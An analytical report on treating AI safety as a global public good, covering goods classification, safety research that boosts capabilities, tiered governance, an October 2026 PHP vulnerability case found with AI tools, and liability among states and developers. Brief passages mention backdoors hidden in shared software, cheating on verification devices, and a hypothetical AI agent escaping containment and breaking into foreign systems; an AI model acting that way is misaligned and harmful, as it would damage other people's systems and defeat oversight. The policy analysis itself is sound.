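Which state is the weakest link depends on the danger. Nobody can train a reckless frontier model in a country without large data centres, however weak its laws are. For that danger, the weakest link is the least careful leading developer, most likely in the United States or China. But criminals can misuse a downloadable model almost anywhere, because they can run it on modest hardware. Paying for a regulator in a poor country would therefore do little to prevent a training accident in California, but could do much more to reduce fraud or deepfakes.

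### Which parts of AI safety are public goods?

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether people can be prevented from using them (excludability). Public goods are neither rival nor excludable, and private goods are both. Club goods, such as satellite networks, are excludable but not rival. Common goods, such as fish in the ocean, are rival but not excludable. The table applies these tests to six items in AI safety. The classification is a judgement, and some items would change category if their owners treated them differently.

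| Item | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of an AI catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| Published evaluation method | No | No | Public |
| Published test questions | Partly | No | Common |
| Withheld model | Only when crowded | Yes | Club |
| Compute for testing | Yes | Yes | Private |
| A specialist's working time | Yes | Yes | Private |

Avoiding a catastrophe is the purest example of AI safety as a global public good. If a model that could help somebody start a pandemic never gets out of control, Norway's protection does not reduce Nigeria's, and nobody could sell that protection to one country and withhold it from the other.

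A published evaluation method is also a public good. Testers in Nairobi and Seoul can both use it without getting in each other's way. But they also need a model to test and compute to run the tests, and others can withhold both. A government that has neither can do little with the method, even if it is free.

Published test questions lose their value more easily than published methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that a model's score can be artificially high if its training data overlapped with the test. Each developer that trains on the questions, even by accident, makes them less informative for everyone else. Keeping the questions secret preserves their value but turns them into a club good, available only to those given access.

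A model withheld from general release is a club good because its developer decides who can use it and one user's questions don't use up the model. Too many users can still slow each other down, since they share the chips that run it. Clubs can also produce public goods, such as the Firefox repairs that advanced models helped make.

Compute and specialists' time are private goods. An hour of chip time used to test one model can't be used to test another, and an engineer who joins a laboratory in San Francisco is no longer available to a ministry in Dhaka. Giving a country either resource may be a good way to produce a public good, but it leaves the provider with less for other uses.

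Few things fully meet the textbook definition of a public good, which *Pure and Impure Public Goods* describes as highly restrictive. Blomquist and colleagues deal with this by separating the core good, safety itself, from the tools that provide it. Safety can be public even when the tools are secret, scarce or expensive. This is sensible, but it means that classifying safety as a public good doesn't help a government predict which tools it will be able to get.

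AI safety work can be a public good without being a global one. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021) adds two properties to the usual non-rivalry and non-excludability: the aggregation rule and the spillover range, or how far the benefits reach. Preventing a pandemic helps everyone, while fixing medical translation in Tigrinya mainly helps the people who speak it. The fix is still a public good for them, because one patient's correct translation takes nothing from another's.

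The Samuelson condition still applies to such regional goods, but it sums the benefits to fewer people, and here most of them are poor. The repair could easily be worth more than it costs and still get no funding from a developer or a distant government. A programme that funded only goods with worldwide benefits would not address many of the failures that non-frontier states have to manage.

### Three layers and four statements

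Blomquist and colleagues divide the public goods connected with AI into technical, knowledge and institutional layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable systems and the tools for testing them. Its benefits resemble those of clean air, but people have to build and maintain the systems.

The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of what AI can do and how it fails. The paper leaves open whether this is a public good in its own right or a means to one, as medical knowledge is a means to health. A finding may be free for anyone to read but usable only by people in a handful of institutions.

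The institutional layer includes rules, procedures for responding to incidents and the capacity to govern. One government can copy another's procedure without leaving the other worse off. Officials who can make the procedure work are in shorter supply, and a ministry may have to compete with companies to hire them.

If a chatbot started giving patients dangerous instructions in a neglected language, the response would involve all three layers. Its developer would need a technical safeguard, researchers would need to find out why the model fails in that language, and the health ministry would need a procedure for reporting the fault and withdrawing the chatbot from its clinics. Sharing the safeguard alone would leave the ministry unprepared for the next fault.

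Four international statements from 2024 used the language of global public goods, but they applied it to different things.

The Venice statement has the closest connection to catastrophic risk. Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on it in September 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reproduces their argument that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". The scientists proposed an international body to bring together national safety authorities. They also wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, and wanted research funds to eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

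Blomquist and colleagues read the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public goods. In the statement, the scientists apply the term to safety as a whole. That is the stronger claim, because a developer can withhold a protocol from others but can't exclude them from the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. The scientists also saw that calling safety a public good would not be enough to make states contribute. They suggested making market access depend on compliance with global standards, which is a selective incentive in Olson's sense.

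The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed during the United Nations General Assembly in the same month, is about inclusive scientific understanding of AI. Blomquist and colleagues therefore identify scientific knowledge as its public good, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the declaration as promoting AI itself as a global public good. These ideas are very different, because published science is open to anyone who can read it, while most leading AI models are products whose owners charge for access and can cut it off.

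A Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the public good in the report is the ability to govern AI, which countries can improve by learning from each other's policies. The report covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, so its subject is much broader than preventing catastrophes.

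*Governing AI for Humanity*, by the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, goes furthest in applying the term "public good". Blomquist and colleagues find several public goods in it, including knowledge, standards, institutional capacity and infrastructure. The passage they quote applies the term to pooled scientific knowledge, which fits the economic definition well. Infrastructure fits much less well, since a chip or a training place can go to only one user at a time. The advisory body's proposals for a global fund and a network to develop capacity may still be good ideas, but they need a different justification, such as fairness or strengthening a weak link.

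Which good people mean by "AI safety" affects who has to provide it. If they mean the absence of a catastrophe, most of the work falls to the developers and states that could cause one. If they mean the capacity to use and govern AI, rich countries would have to send money, training and equipment to poorer ones. Pakistan and Norway could both agree that AI safety is a global public good, but Pakistan might expect technology transfer while Norway expected more testing before release.

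Some critics reject the public-goods approach more generally. Blomquist and colleagues describe an objection from the debate over COVID-19 vaccines that the theory presents public action as a repair for markets that supply too little, and so draws attention away from unequal access. This is a fair criticism of the Samuelson condition, which adds up what a good is worth to each state, because a rich state can usually offer more money for the same protection than a poor one. The condition gives the efficient amount of safety but doesn't determine how states should share the cost. Blomquist and colleagues also consider whether treating safety as everyone's duty could weaken the particular responsibility of leading developers.

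### When safety research makes models stronger

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which complicates sharing it. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. The method can make a model less likely to give harmful advice, but it also makes the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that improves performance.

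Safety and capability research often overlap because both benefit from understanding how models work. Researchers who can see how a model reaches its answers may find a hidden fault, but they may also learn how to build a better model. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and add that some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work. For example, an AI system that supervises a stronger one has to be fairly capable itself.

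Some safety work also benefits the company that pays for it, which partly eases the problem of undersupply. UN DESA's list of aggregation rules includes such "joint products", where one activity produces a public benefit along with others. A company has a commercial reason to pay for safety work that customers will notice, such as making its model more reliable. It has much less reason to pay for a test whose main effect could be to delay a release. Markets will therefore probably supply some kinds of safety fairly well and neglect others, and total spending on "safety" won't show which kinds are neglected.

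Blomquist and colleagues warn of safety-washing, in which an organisation presents capabilities work as safety work. A government that counted such work towards a country's contribution would overestimate how much of the public good it was getting.

The overlap gives rival states a reason to be careful about what they share. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating on safety research: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four kinds of research against these risks and judge verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

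Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the hardware behind it. An inspector might confirm how much compute a company used for a training run without learning how to train a better model. But inspectors could also learn about a data centre's security, and a state that helped design the checking device might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see.

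Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for what companies should report. They mostly record what all the parties already know, so they reveal little. States can still steer the process to favour their own industries. A document that contains only shared knowledge is low-risk, but it also won't solve an unsolved technical problem.

Infrastructure is harder to share because it has many uses. For example, a computing cluster built for safety research could also train a harmful model. Software for running tests is less sensitive, and governments already share some of it. The international network of AI safety institutes used British and Singaporean testing software in a pilot exercise.

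Evaluations range from harmless to very sensitive. To find out the worst a model can do, testers try to draw out its best performance on dangerous tasks, and developers can use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased content carry much less of this risk.

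This helps explain an apparent disagreement between the two papers. Blomquist and colleagues include testing protocols among the kinds of safety work that can be separated from capabilities, along with incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas. A general testing procedure can be quite safe to publish, but the best methods for measuring a model's skill at cyberattack may not be.

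Both papers rely on expert judgement, and neither measures how much a shared result has helped a rival. Bucknall and colleagues chose not to assess the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ranking is a guide to what rivals can share at low risk, which may not be what would reduce the danger most.

Rivals have shared safety technology before when one side saw an advantage in it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans would be safer if no Soviet weapon went off by accident. In Olson's terms, the United States valued the good enough to provide it without being paid.

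Much of the testing that non-frontier states need falls near the safe end of this range. Bucknall and colleagues expect global cooperation to be especially useful for evaluating models in many languages, because no single country has all the linguistic and cultural expertise required. If a Kenyan team found dangerous errors in a chatbot's Swahili medical advice, its findings would reveal very little about how to build a stronger model. Frontier states would therefore struggle to justify withholding the methods for such tests on national security grounds.

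## How would a tiered approach divide the work between levels of government?

The theory of public goods explains why states do too little for AI safety, but it doesn't assign tasks to anyone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that governments first tackle problems that appear locally or nationally, such as unreliable infrastructure or poor testing of AI systems. The resulting rules and institutions would become the basis for regional and global ones, and every level would keep clear responsibility for its own safety measures. They call this approach "graduated" and, at one point, "local first".

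Blomquist and colleagues argue that governments could use agencies and laws they already have, and that fixing local problems often reduces global risks too. Calling a problem global from the start can also dilute responsibility. They add that the approach could help bridge the gap between states that develop advanced AI and states that mainly manage its effects, presumably because both groups could begin work on their own.

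The proposal divides the work between levels of government and also sets a sequence, starting locally and moving to the global level. Governments could adopt the division without the sequence. For example, a team testing Swahili chatbots in Mombasa and an international inspectorate could start work at the same time.

Blomquist and colleagues frame a research agenda and don't recommend specific policies. They don't settle who would assign the tasks, who would pay for them or what would happen if a level of government failed to do its part. Their one practical rule is to match the solution to the problem. It wastes time to negotiate a treaty about something a single company can do, or to concentrate on single companies when only coordination between states would work. Economists who study federal states have spent decades on similar questions, and their answers can fill some of the gaps.

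### Who should do the work, and who should pay?

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level able to do a job should do it. The modern version comes from Catholic social teaching, and the European Union later wrote it into its treaties. Local officials usually know more about local conditions, and the people affected can hold them to account more easily. But local governments can't do every job. A town council can check whether its own benefits software treats people fairly, but it can't find out whether a frontier model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

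*On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments* (Shani and Reingewertz, 2024) models the choice of level as a balance of three forces. Differences in what people want favour lower levels, while economies of scale favour higher ones. Spillovers, or effects on people outside a territory, also favour higher levels, though a regional government can often handle spillovers between neighbouring towns without the national one. The model covers levels within a country, but the same forces apply between countries. Testing medical chatbots in Tigrinya has small spillovers and depends on local knowledge. Testing for help with biological weapons has worldwide spillovers and needs rare specialists, so it makes little sense for 190 governments each to do it.

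The principle of fiscal equivalence comes from Olson (1969), *The Principle of “Fiscal Equivalence”*. As *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* explains it, the area that benefits from a policy should coincide with the territory of the government that runs and finances it. A government whose territory is too small ignores the benefits to outsiders and does too little, while one whose territory is too large makes some taxpayers pay for policies that don't benefit them.

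For frontier AI, the two principles conflict. The lowest level of government able to supervise a developer is usually its home state, but people everywhere benefit from that supervision. Suppose an extra round of tests costs $10 million and prevents expected harm worth $6 million at home and $30 million abroad. The tests are worth more than three times their cost, but a home government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens won't pay for them. If other countries contributed $5 million, both sides would gain.

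Taken literally, fiscal equivalence would have Kenya help pay to test an American company's product, which seems unfair. The principle treats safety as a service that people buy together. If an unsafe model is instead a hazard that its maker imposes on others, the maker should pay. That is fairer, but the home government would still be reluctant, because it would be imposing a $10 million cost on its own industry for a $6 million benefit to its own citizens. Other states would need some way to influence its decision.

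### Tasks by level

The table applies these principles to five tasks. It departs from fiscal equivalence where the people who benefit are too poor to pay, and where a company creates the risk, in which case the company pays. The aggregation rule for each task is sum, best shot or weakest link. None of the assignments comes from Blomquist and colleagues, and other choices are defensible.

| Task | Level | Aggregation rule | Who acts | Who pays | Who answers |
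|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-language testing | Local or regional | Best shot within each language | A team that speaks the language | Developers selling there; donors where markets are small | The developer, once it knows of a fault |
| Protection of infrastructure | Local and national | Weakest link within each network | The operator, such as a hospital or power company | The operator, with public help if needed | The operator, to a national regulator |
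| Incident reporting | National, with global pooling | Sum, with extra weight for neglected places | Users and developers report to a national authority | Each state; richer states fund the pool | The national authority |
| Pre-deployment testing | National, in the developer's home state | Weakest link among frontier developers | The developer, with checks by an AI safety institute | The developer | The developer; the home state for the checks |
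| Verification of international commitments | Global | Weakest link among the parties | International inspectors | Member states, according to means | Each state for keeping its word |

Whoever answers for a task must explain any failure and put it right. Whether they also owe compensation is a question of liability.

Local-language testing follows the best-shot rule because one good set of Swahili tests can serve Kenya, Tanzania and every other country where people speak the language. A single regional team would therefore be cheaper than several national ones. But regional goods are hard to fund. *Regional public goods and international organizations* (Sandler, 2006) finds that they face many obstacles that national and global goods do not. A government can tax its citizens to pay for a national good, and rich states might pay for a global good because they also benefit from it. A Swahili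 testing centre has neither advantage, which is why the table lists developers and donors as funders.

Each incident report adds to what investigators know, but some add more than others. Investigators learn very little from the hundredth American report of a known fault, while the first report from Malawi may reveal a problem nobody had looked for.

The table still needs a rule for what happens when the responsible party misses a deadline. A simple rule would let the next level up step in. National governments do this to local ones fairly often. Between sovereign states, it would require advance consent, which states rarely want to give.

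### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of the world's websites. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) explains that on 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker control a web server without a password. The flaws were in ordinary software, but researchers had used AI to turn an old weakness into a usable attack. The response involved private companies, a small foundation, government agencies and millions of server owners.

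The discovery took two attempts. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, commissioned an audit of PHP's code. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that the budget covered only the most critical parts. While the foundation was handling the findings, one of its developers noticed signs of what became the first flaw, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team couldn't agree on one.

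On 30 July 2026, Calif, a Californian security company, began a new audit with OpenAI's tools. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the company identified a usable attack on 11 August. OpenAI's own researchers reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found another way to attack.

Finding the flaws was a best-shot task, since one success was enough to start a repair for everyone. A single discovery can also be enough for an attack. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Nobody knows how the attacker got the information.

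Early warning depended on secrecy, which a leak by any one participant could end. OpenAI and its partners told the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and some international partners before the release. Companies that package PHP for their customers also received the fix early. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), OpenAI would choose who hears first in such cases based on an organisation's protective role, how much time it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. A small cyber agency in a poor country could easily qualify on the first two criteria but not on the third.

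The secrecy broke down on 20 October. A self-employed consultant posted the flaws' reference numbers online after a contact said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of the attack by mistake, and the next morning the security company Chainguard released its repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the foundation's complaint that this let attackers study the repair before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision. The industry's rules for sharing such information are voluntary and "not legally binding", according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, so nobody had to answer formally for the leaks.

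Writing the patch was another best-shot task, and it was poorly funded. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Its 2024 income was $683,550, according to Open Source Tech Hub's *How the PHP Foundation Advanced Core Development and Community Support in 2024* (2025). Under fiscal equivalence, website owners worldwide would share the cost, but donors and German taxpayers paid for much of the early work.

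IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站* (2026) reports that after the flaws became public, OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its AI for defenders with few resources. That is almost 1,500 times the foundation's 2024 income. The access should help defenders find flaws and respond to attacks, but it would do less about the foundation's shortage of people and lack of a good way to settle a disagreement, which delayed the PHP repair for two years.

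Installation was the slowest step. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 websites that were not yet showing a fixed version the day after the release. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 95.6% of the sites showed a fixed version two days after the release. On cloud servers where each owner has to install updates, 12.5% did after two days and 22.7% after two weeks. These are minimum figures, because some repairs don't change the version number a server displays.

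Within one organisation, installing patches is a weakest-link task, since a single forgotten server can let an attacker in. Across the world, security is closer to the sum of everyone's efforts. An unpatched shop in Ohio mainly endangers its own customers, although attackers can also use its server to attack others. IPinfo's figures suggest that server owners, the lowest level, often can't do this job in the sense that subsidiarity requires, whereas a hosting company can protect thousands of sites with one decision.

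National agencies mostly told others what to do. On 21 October, Kenya's ICT ministry ordered public bodies to list their PHP systems, prepare to update them and consider disconnecting any they couldn't secure, according to Radio Generation's *State issues urgent cybersecurity alert over vulnerabilities in Government systems* (2026). CISA gave US federal agencies until 29 October to install the PHP fix but could only encourage everyone else to do so, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026).

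Incident reports were incomplete. The FBI asked victims to save their server logs and report break-ins, according to Daily Maverick's *SA’s Presidency website taken down as cybersecurity flaw sparks warnings* (2026). One security company said attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how they had got in. About two weeks after the patch, confirmed damage included 25 compromised devices in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). All four have strong technology industries, so the list may partly reflect where people were looking.

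### Would developers move to laxer countries?

If each country starts with its own rules, companies have a reason to look for countries with lenient rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". The danger depends on the task, because a government that can delay a model's release might give developers a reason to move, but a team that tests Swahili chatbots does not.

Moving a frontier developer would be hard, since its specialists may not want to emigrate and most of the large computers are in the United States. But the company could build its next data centre or rent computing power abroad without moving its headquarters. A threat to build abroad might be enough to make a government weaken its rules.

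Governments can reduce the incentive by attaching legal duties to the sale of a product instead of to the place where the developer trained it. Small countries have little leverage alone, but they could adopt a joint standard and negotiate together. Duties tied to sales don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, and they offer limited protection against one that anybody can download.

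Those gaps are a reason to set a common minimum for pre-deployment testing and let each country demand more. Because so few states host frontier training, the minimum could cover most of it even if some governments didn't sign. But it would cover very little if the United States and China both stayed out.

### Tasks without means

A tiered approach could also become an excuse to leave poor countries to cope alone. Kenya's order to list, patch or disconnect systems was easy to write, but every ministry then needed someone who could carry it out. Africtelegraph's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that many African hosting services run versions of PHP that no longer get official updates, often to keep old business software working. In two earlier emergencies, African organisations took longer than the world average to install fixes.

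The PHP figures show, however, that neglected servers are a problem in wealthy countries too. A week after the release, the United States had 10.3 million services known to be vulnerable, more than any other country, and Germany had over 4 million. ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Check Point that the flaws had affected 4% of organisations in Africa and 14% in Europe. These percentages don't prove that African defences were better, because Europe has more websites to attack and more people watching for attacks.

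Blomquist and colleagues say that any global framework should include capacity building and knowledge transfer. A stricter version would forbid assigning a task without the means to do it. If donors promised a country money for a testing team and didn't deliver, they would be accountable for the missing tests, and the country would be accountable only for how it used what it received.

A state that can't do a task could also hand it to someone who can. For example, it might move ministry websites to hosting companies that install updates automatically. That would probably be faster than training an administrator for every server, but it would make the government more dependent on a supplier, quite possibly a foreign one.

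OpenAI has suggested going much further, with constant scanning of the whole internet that would either warn the owners of vulnerable sites or repair the sites directly. This would put a private company in charge of a local task worldwide. Repairs can also break things. The US director of national intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a November outage at the National Security Agency. OpenAI's plan would first need to specify who would be responsible if an automatic repair shut down, for example, a clinic's booking system in Lusaka.

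### Is starting locally too slow?

The attacks on PHP spread within hours, too fast for any government to negotiate a warning system. Cloudflare, which carries and filters a large share of web traffic, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. By the end of the day there had been millions, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*.

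Despite those numbers, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed three weeks after the patch. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) attributes this partly to how hard the attack was to carry out on real systems. The world may have been lucky that the flaw was of this type. The case shows how quickly a threat can cross borders, but not that slow institutions always lead to disaster.

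The objection to working from local to global is stronger for the most dangerous AI systems. Aviation and nuclear safety grew from national rules, often after accidents, and that route is acceptable only if the early accidents are survivable. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that safety measures are likely to be far harder to add after deployment, and that the chance to correct mistakes may disappear. This warning is in tension with "local first", but their rule of matching the solution to the problem allows some tasks to start at the global level.

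The tasks best suited to international coordination are those in which harm could cross borders before governments had time to agree on a response, or in which one careless participant could undo everyone else's work. Early warning meets both tests. Verification also belongs at the international level, because states can't check each other's promises without agreeing on how to do it. Local-language testing and most protection of infrastructure meet neither test, so governments can start them locally without waiting for others.

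A global warning system could begin with little more than a list of contacts, an agreed format and regular exercises. Deciding how widely to share a warning is harder. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret warning, the chance of at least one leak would be 85% with 190 national agencies and about 10% with ten regional centres. The real probabilities are unknown, but the lower risk of telling fewer recipients gives regional centres a useful role. A centre with secure facilities could receive the warning for countries that lack them, prepare instructions in their languages and send these out as soon as a patch was ready.

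## Who answers for harm when many states share the work?

The more parties share a task, the easier it is for each to blame the others when it fails. Suppose a regional warning centre held back an alert and criminals then broke into a hospital's computers. The centre could blame the software's developer, the developer could blame the hospital for running an old version, and the hospital could blame the ministry for never sending a technician. Each might be partly right, and the patients might still receive no compensation.

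Blomquist and colleagues see a central tension between treating AI safety as a global public good and holding particular actors accountable. Many people now hold the leading developers and their home states responsible, which gives those few actors a clear moral reason to act. But if safety is a shared good, providing it can start to look like everyone's responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues want accountability to stay "targeted" at those with the most control over the risk, but they don't work out which laws could achieve that.

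Splitting liability among several parties can make a dangerous choice profitable. Suppose a developer could prevent $60 million in expected harm by spending $10 million to contain its models. If it has to compensate victims in full, it will spend the money. If ten parties split the compensation equally, the developer's share is only $6 million, so skipping containment is cheaper. If other states instead shared the cost of prevention, for example by paying half of the $10 million, the developer would have even more reason to contain its models.

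### Doing the work, paying for it and being liable

A restaurant that poisons somebody is liable even though public inspectors, paid from taxes or licence fees, check its kitchen. AI safety can work the same way. If a Kenyan team used a donor's money to test a chatbot's Swahili, the developer would still be liable for any fault it knew about and left in place.

Testers should answer for careless work, but a passing result is a poor reason to release a developer from liability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Testers can't anticipate every situation in which a model might cause harm, and small changes in the wording of a test can change the result.

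Sometimes either of two parties could have prevented the harm, such as the developer or the clinic when a mistranslation reaches a patient. Many legal systems let the victim claim full compensation from either party and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves. This rule, called joint and several liability, protects victims much better than fixed shares when one of the parties is bankrupt or abroad.

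### What states owe each other

States already have some duty to protect each other from dangerous activities on their own territory. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada paid compensation even though a private company ran the smelter. Lawyers call the general principle the no-harm rule.

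The rule requires due diligence, which is the care that a reasonable government would take given what it knows and what it can do. A state that supervised its AI developers properly would not break the rule just because an accident still happened. In 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, considered a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. It held that due diligence includes adopting suitable rules and enforcing them against private operators. A government that passed an AI safety law but hired nobody to enforce it could therefore fall short.

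The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the consequences of breaking such rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation. Ministries, courts and provincial authorities count as the state, but private companies generally don't. According to the World Economic Forum's *International law cannot keep up with cyber-criminals* (2019), a state answers for private conduct only in narrow circumstances, such as when it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. A state is also responsible for private conduct that it directs or controls. A claim over a frontier developer's accident would normally have to rest on the home state's own failure to supervise the developer.

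The articles also partly answer the dilution objection. Where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ similarly concluded that a state can be responsible for its own contribution even though many others contributed too. The opinion isn't binding, but it weakens the defence that other states do the same.

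A separate set of articles, also from 2001, covers lawful but hazardous activities. Under them, the state where the activity takes place should require authorisation in advance, assess the risk, notify states likely to be harmed and consult them about prevention. The articles cover a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of significant harm, which suits frontier AI. But they apply only to harm caused through "physical consequences". An AI agent that shut down a power grid might qualify, while one that copied government files probably wouldn't. Deciding which states to consult is also hard, because an agent with internet access could reach almost any country. States have never turned either set into a treaty, although courts often rely on the articles on state responsibility.

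Proving the cause of harm is harder for AI than it was in the Trail Smelter case, where scientists could measure the smoke. The best evidence about an AI agent is usually in its developer's records. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, United Nations government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but listed this as a voluntary norm.

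Even a state with good evidence needs a court or tribunal that can hear its case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. Companies and individuals can't bring cases there. The Trail Smelter dispute reached a tribunal because Canada agreed to arbitration.

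### What developers owe under domestic law

Domestic law can bind a developer directly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a developer may not have to report an agent that only breaks into a database. The law also does not require a developer to notify a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered.

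The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, and it is less clear whether it applies to a model that a Californian laboratory has tested but not released.

A victim seeking compensation usually has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also raises a question of intent, because it was written with human hackers in mind. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has yet applied it to a frontier model. The firm argues that telling models to exploit software flaws while their safeguards are off and they have some internet access could count as reckless disregard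 of a known risk.

Two older cases give that argument some support. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. Thirty years later, a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. In both cases, though, somebody had deliberately sent the software into other people's machines, whereas an AI developer could reply that it had tried to contain its agents.

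The EU is making some of these claims easier to prove. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a revised product liability directive that covers software, including AI. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive helps individuals injured by products on the European market, so it would not help a foreign ministry if an unreleased model attacked its website.

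### Equal duties for an unequal problem?

Some critics object to public-goods language because it can spread a duty evenly over countries that contributed very unevenly to the problem. Blomquist and colleagues cite postcolonial writers who argue that seemingly neutral climate rules have worked as a form of economic control. The paper quotes an estimate that the global North has used more than three times its share of the atmosphere's capacity for emissions. The poorest tenth of the world's people produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions, yet poor communities suffer some of the worst effects. The paper also cites an account of the Paris climate talks in which powerful states weakened binding commitments that mattered most to small, exposed states.

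This criticism applies quite well to AI. A safety agreement could require Malawi to monitor risks from models it had no part in building, using money it would otherwise spend on clinics. Nivedita Saksena's objection, from the debate over COVID-19 vaccines, concerns unequal access more than unequal burdens.

Climate law addresses the complaint about equal duties by giving richer states more of them. Article 3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, says states should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. Under Article 4, all parties must report their emissions and plan how to limit them, and the richer countries listed in the convention must also help pay for the work of poorer ones. The convention recognises that how far developing countries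 carry out their commitments will depend on whether the richer ones provide the promised money and technology.

The two parts of the principle can give very different results. Suppose states created a $100 million fund for AI testing. If they divided the cost in proportion to the supercomputing power on their territory, as a rough measure of contribution to the risk, the United States would pay about $75 million, China $15 million and everyone else $10 million. If they used the scale for the United Nations' regular budget, which is based mainly on national income, a measure of capacity, the United States would pay $22 million, China about $20 million and the rest of the world $58 million. A non-frontier state should therefore check which measure an agreement uses before it accepts the term "differentiated".

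The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities works fairly well on paper as a reply to the postcolonial critics, because it rejects equal duties and gives a reason. It works less well as a guarantee, because richer countries can agree to lead and then fail to pay, and the convention has no court that can make them. The principle also does little to settle liability. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they specified in the accompanying decision that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The principle can settle who does the work of AI safety and who pays for it, but victims would need other rules to get compensation.

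The principle only partly addresses Saksena's point. A poor country could be exempt from every cost and still have no access to a vaccine or a capable AI model. Technology transfer would help, but an agreement would have to provide for it separately and specify what the recipient could do with the technology.

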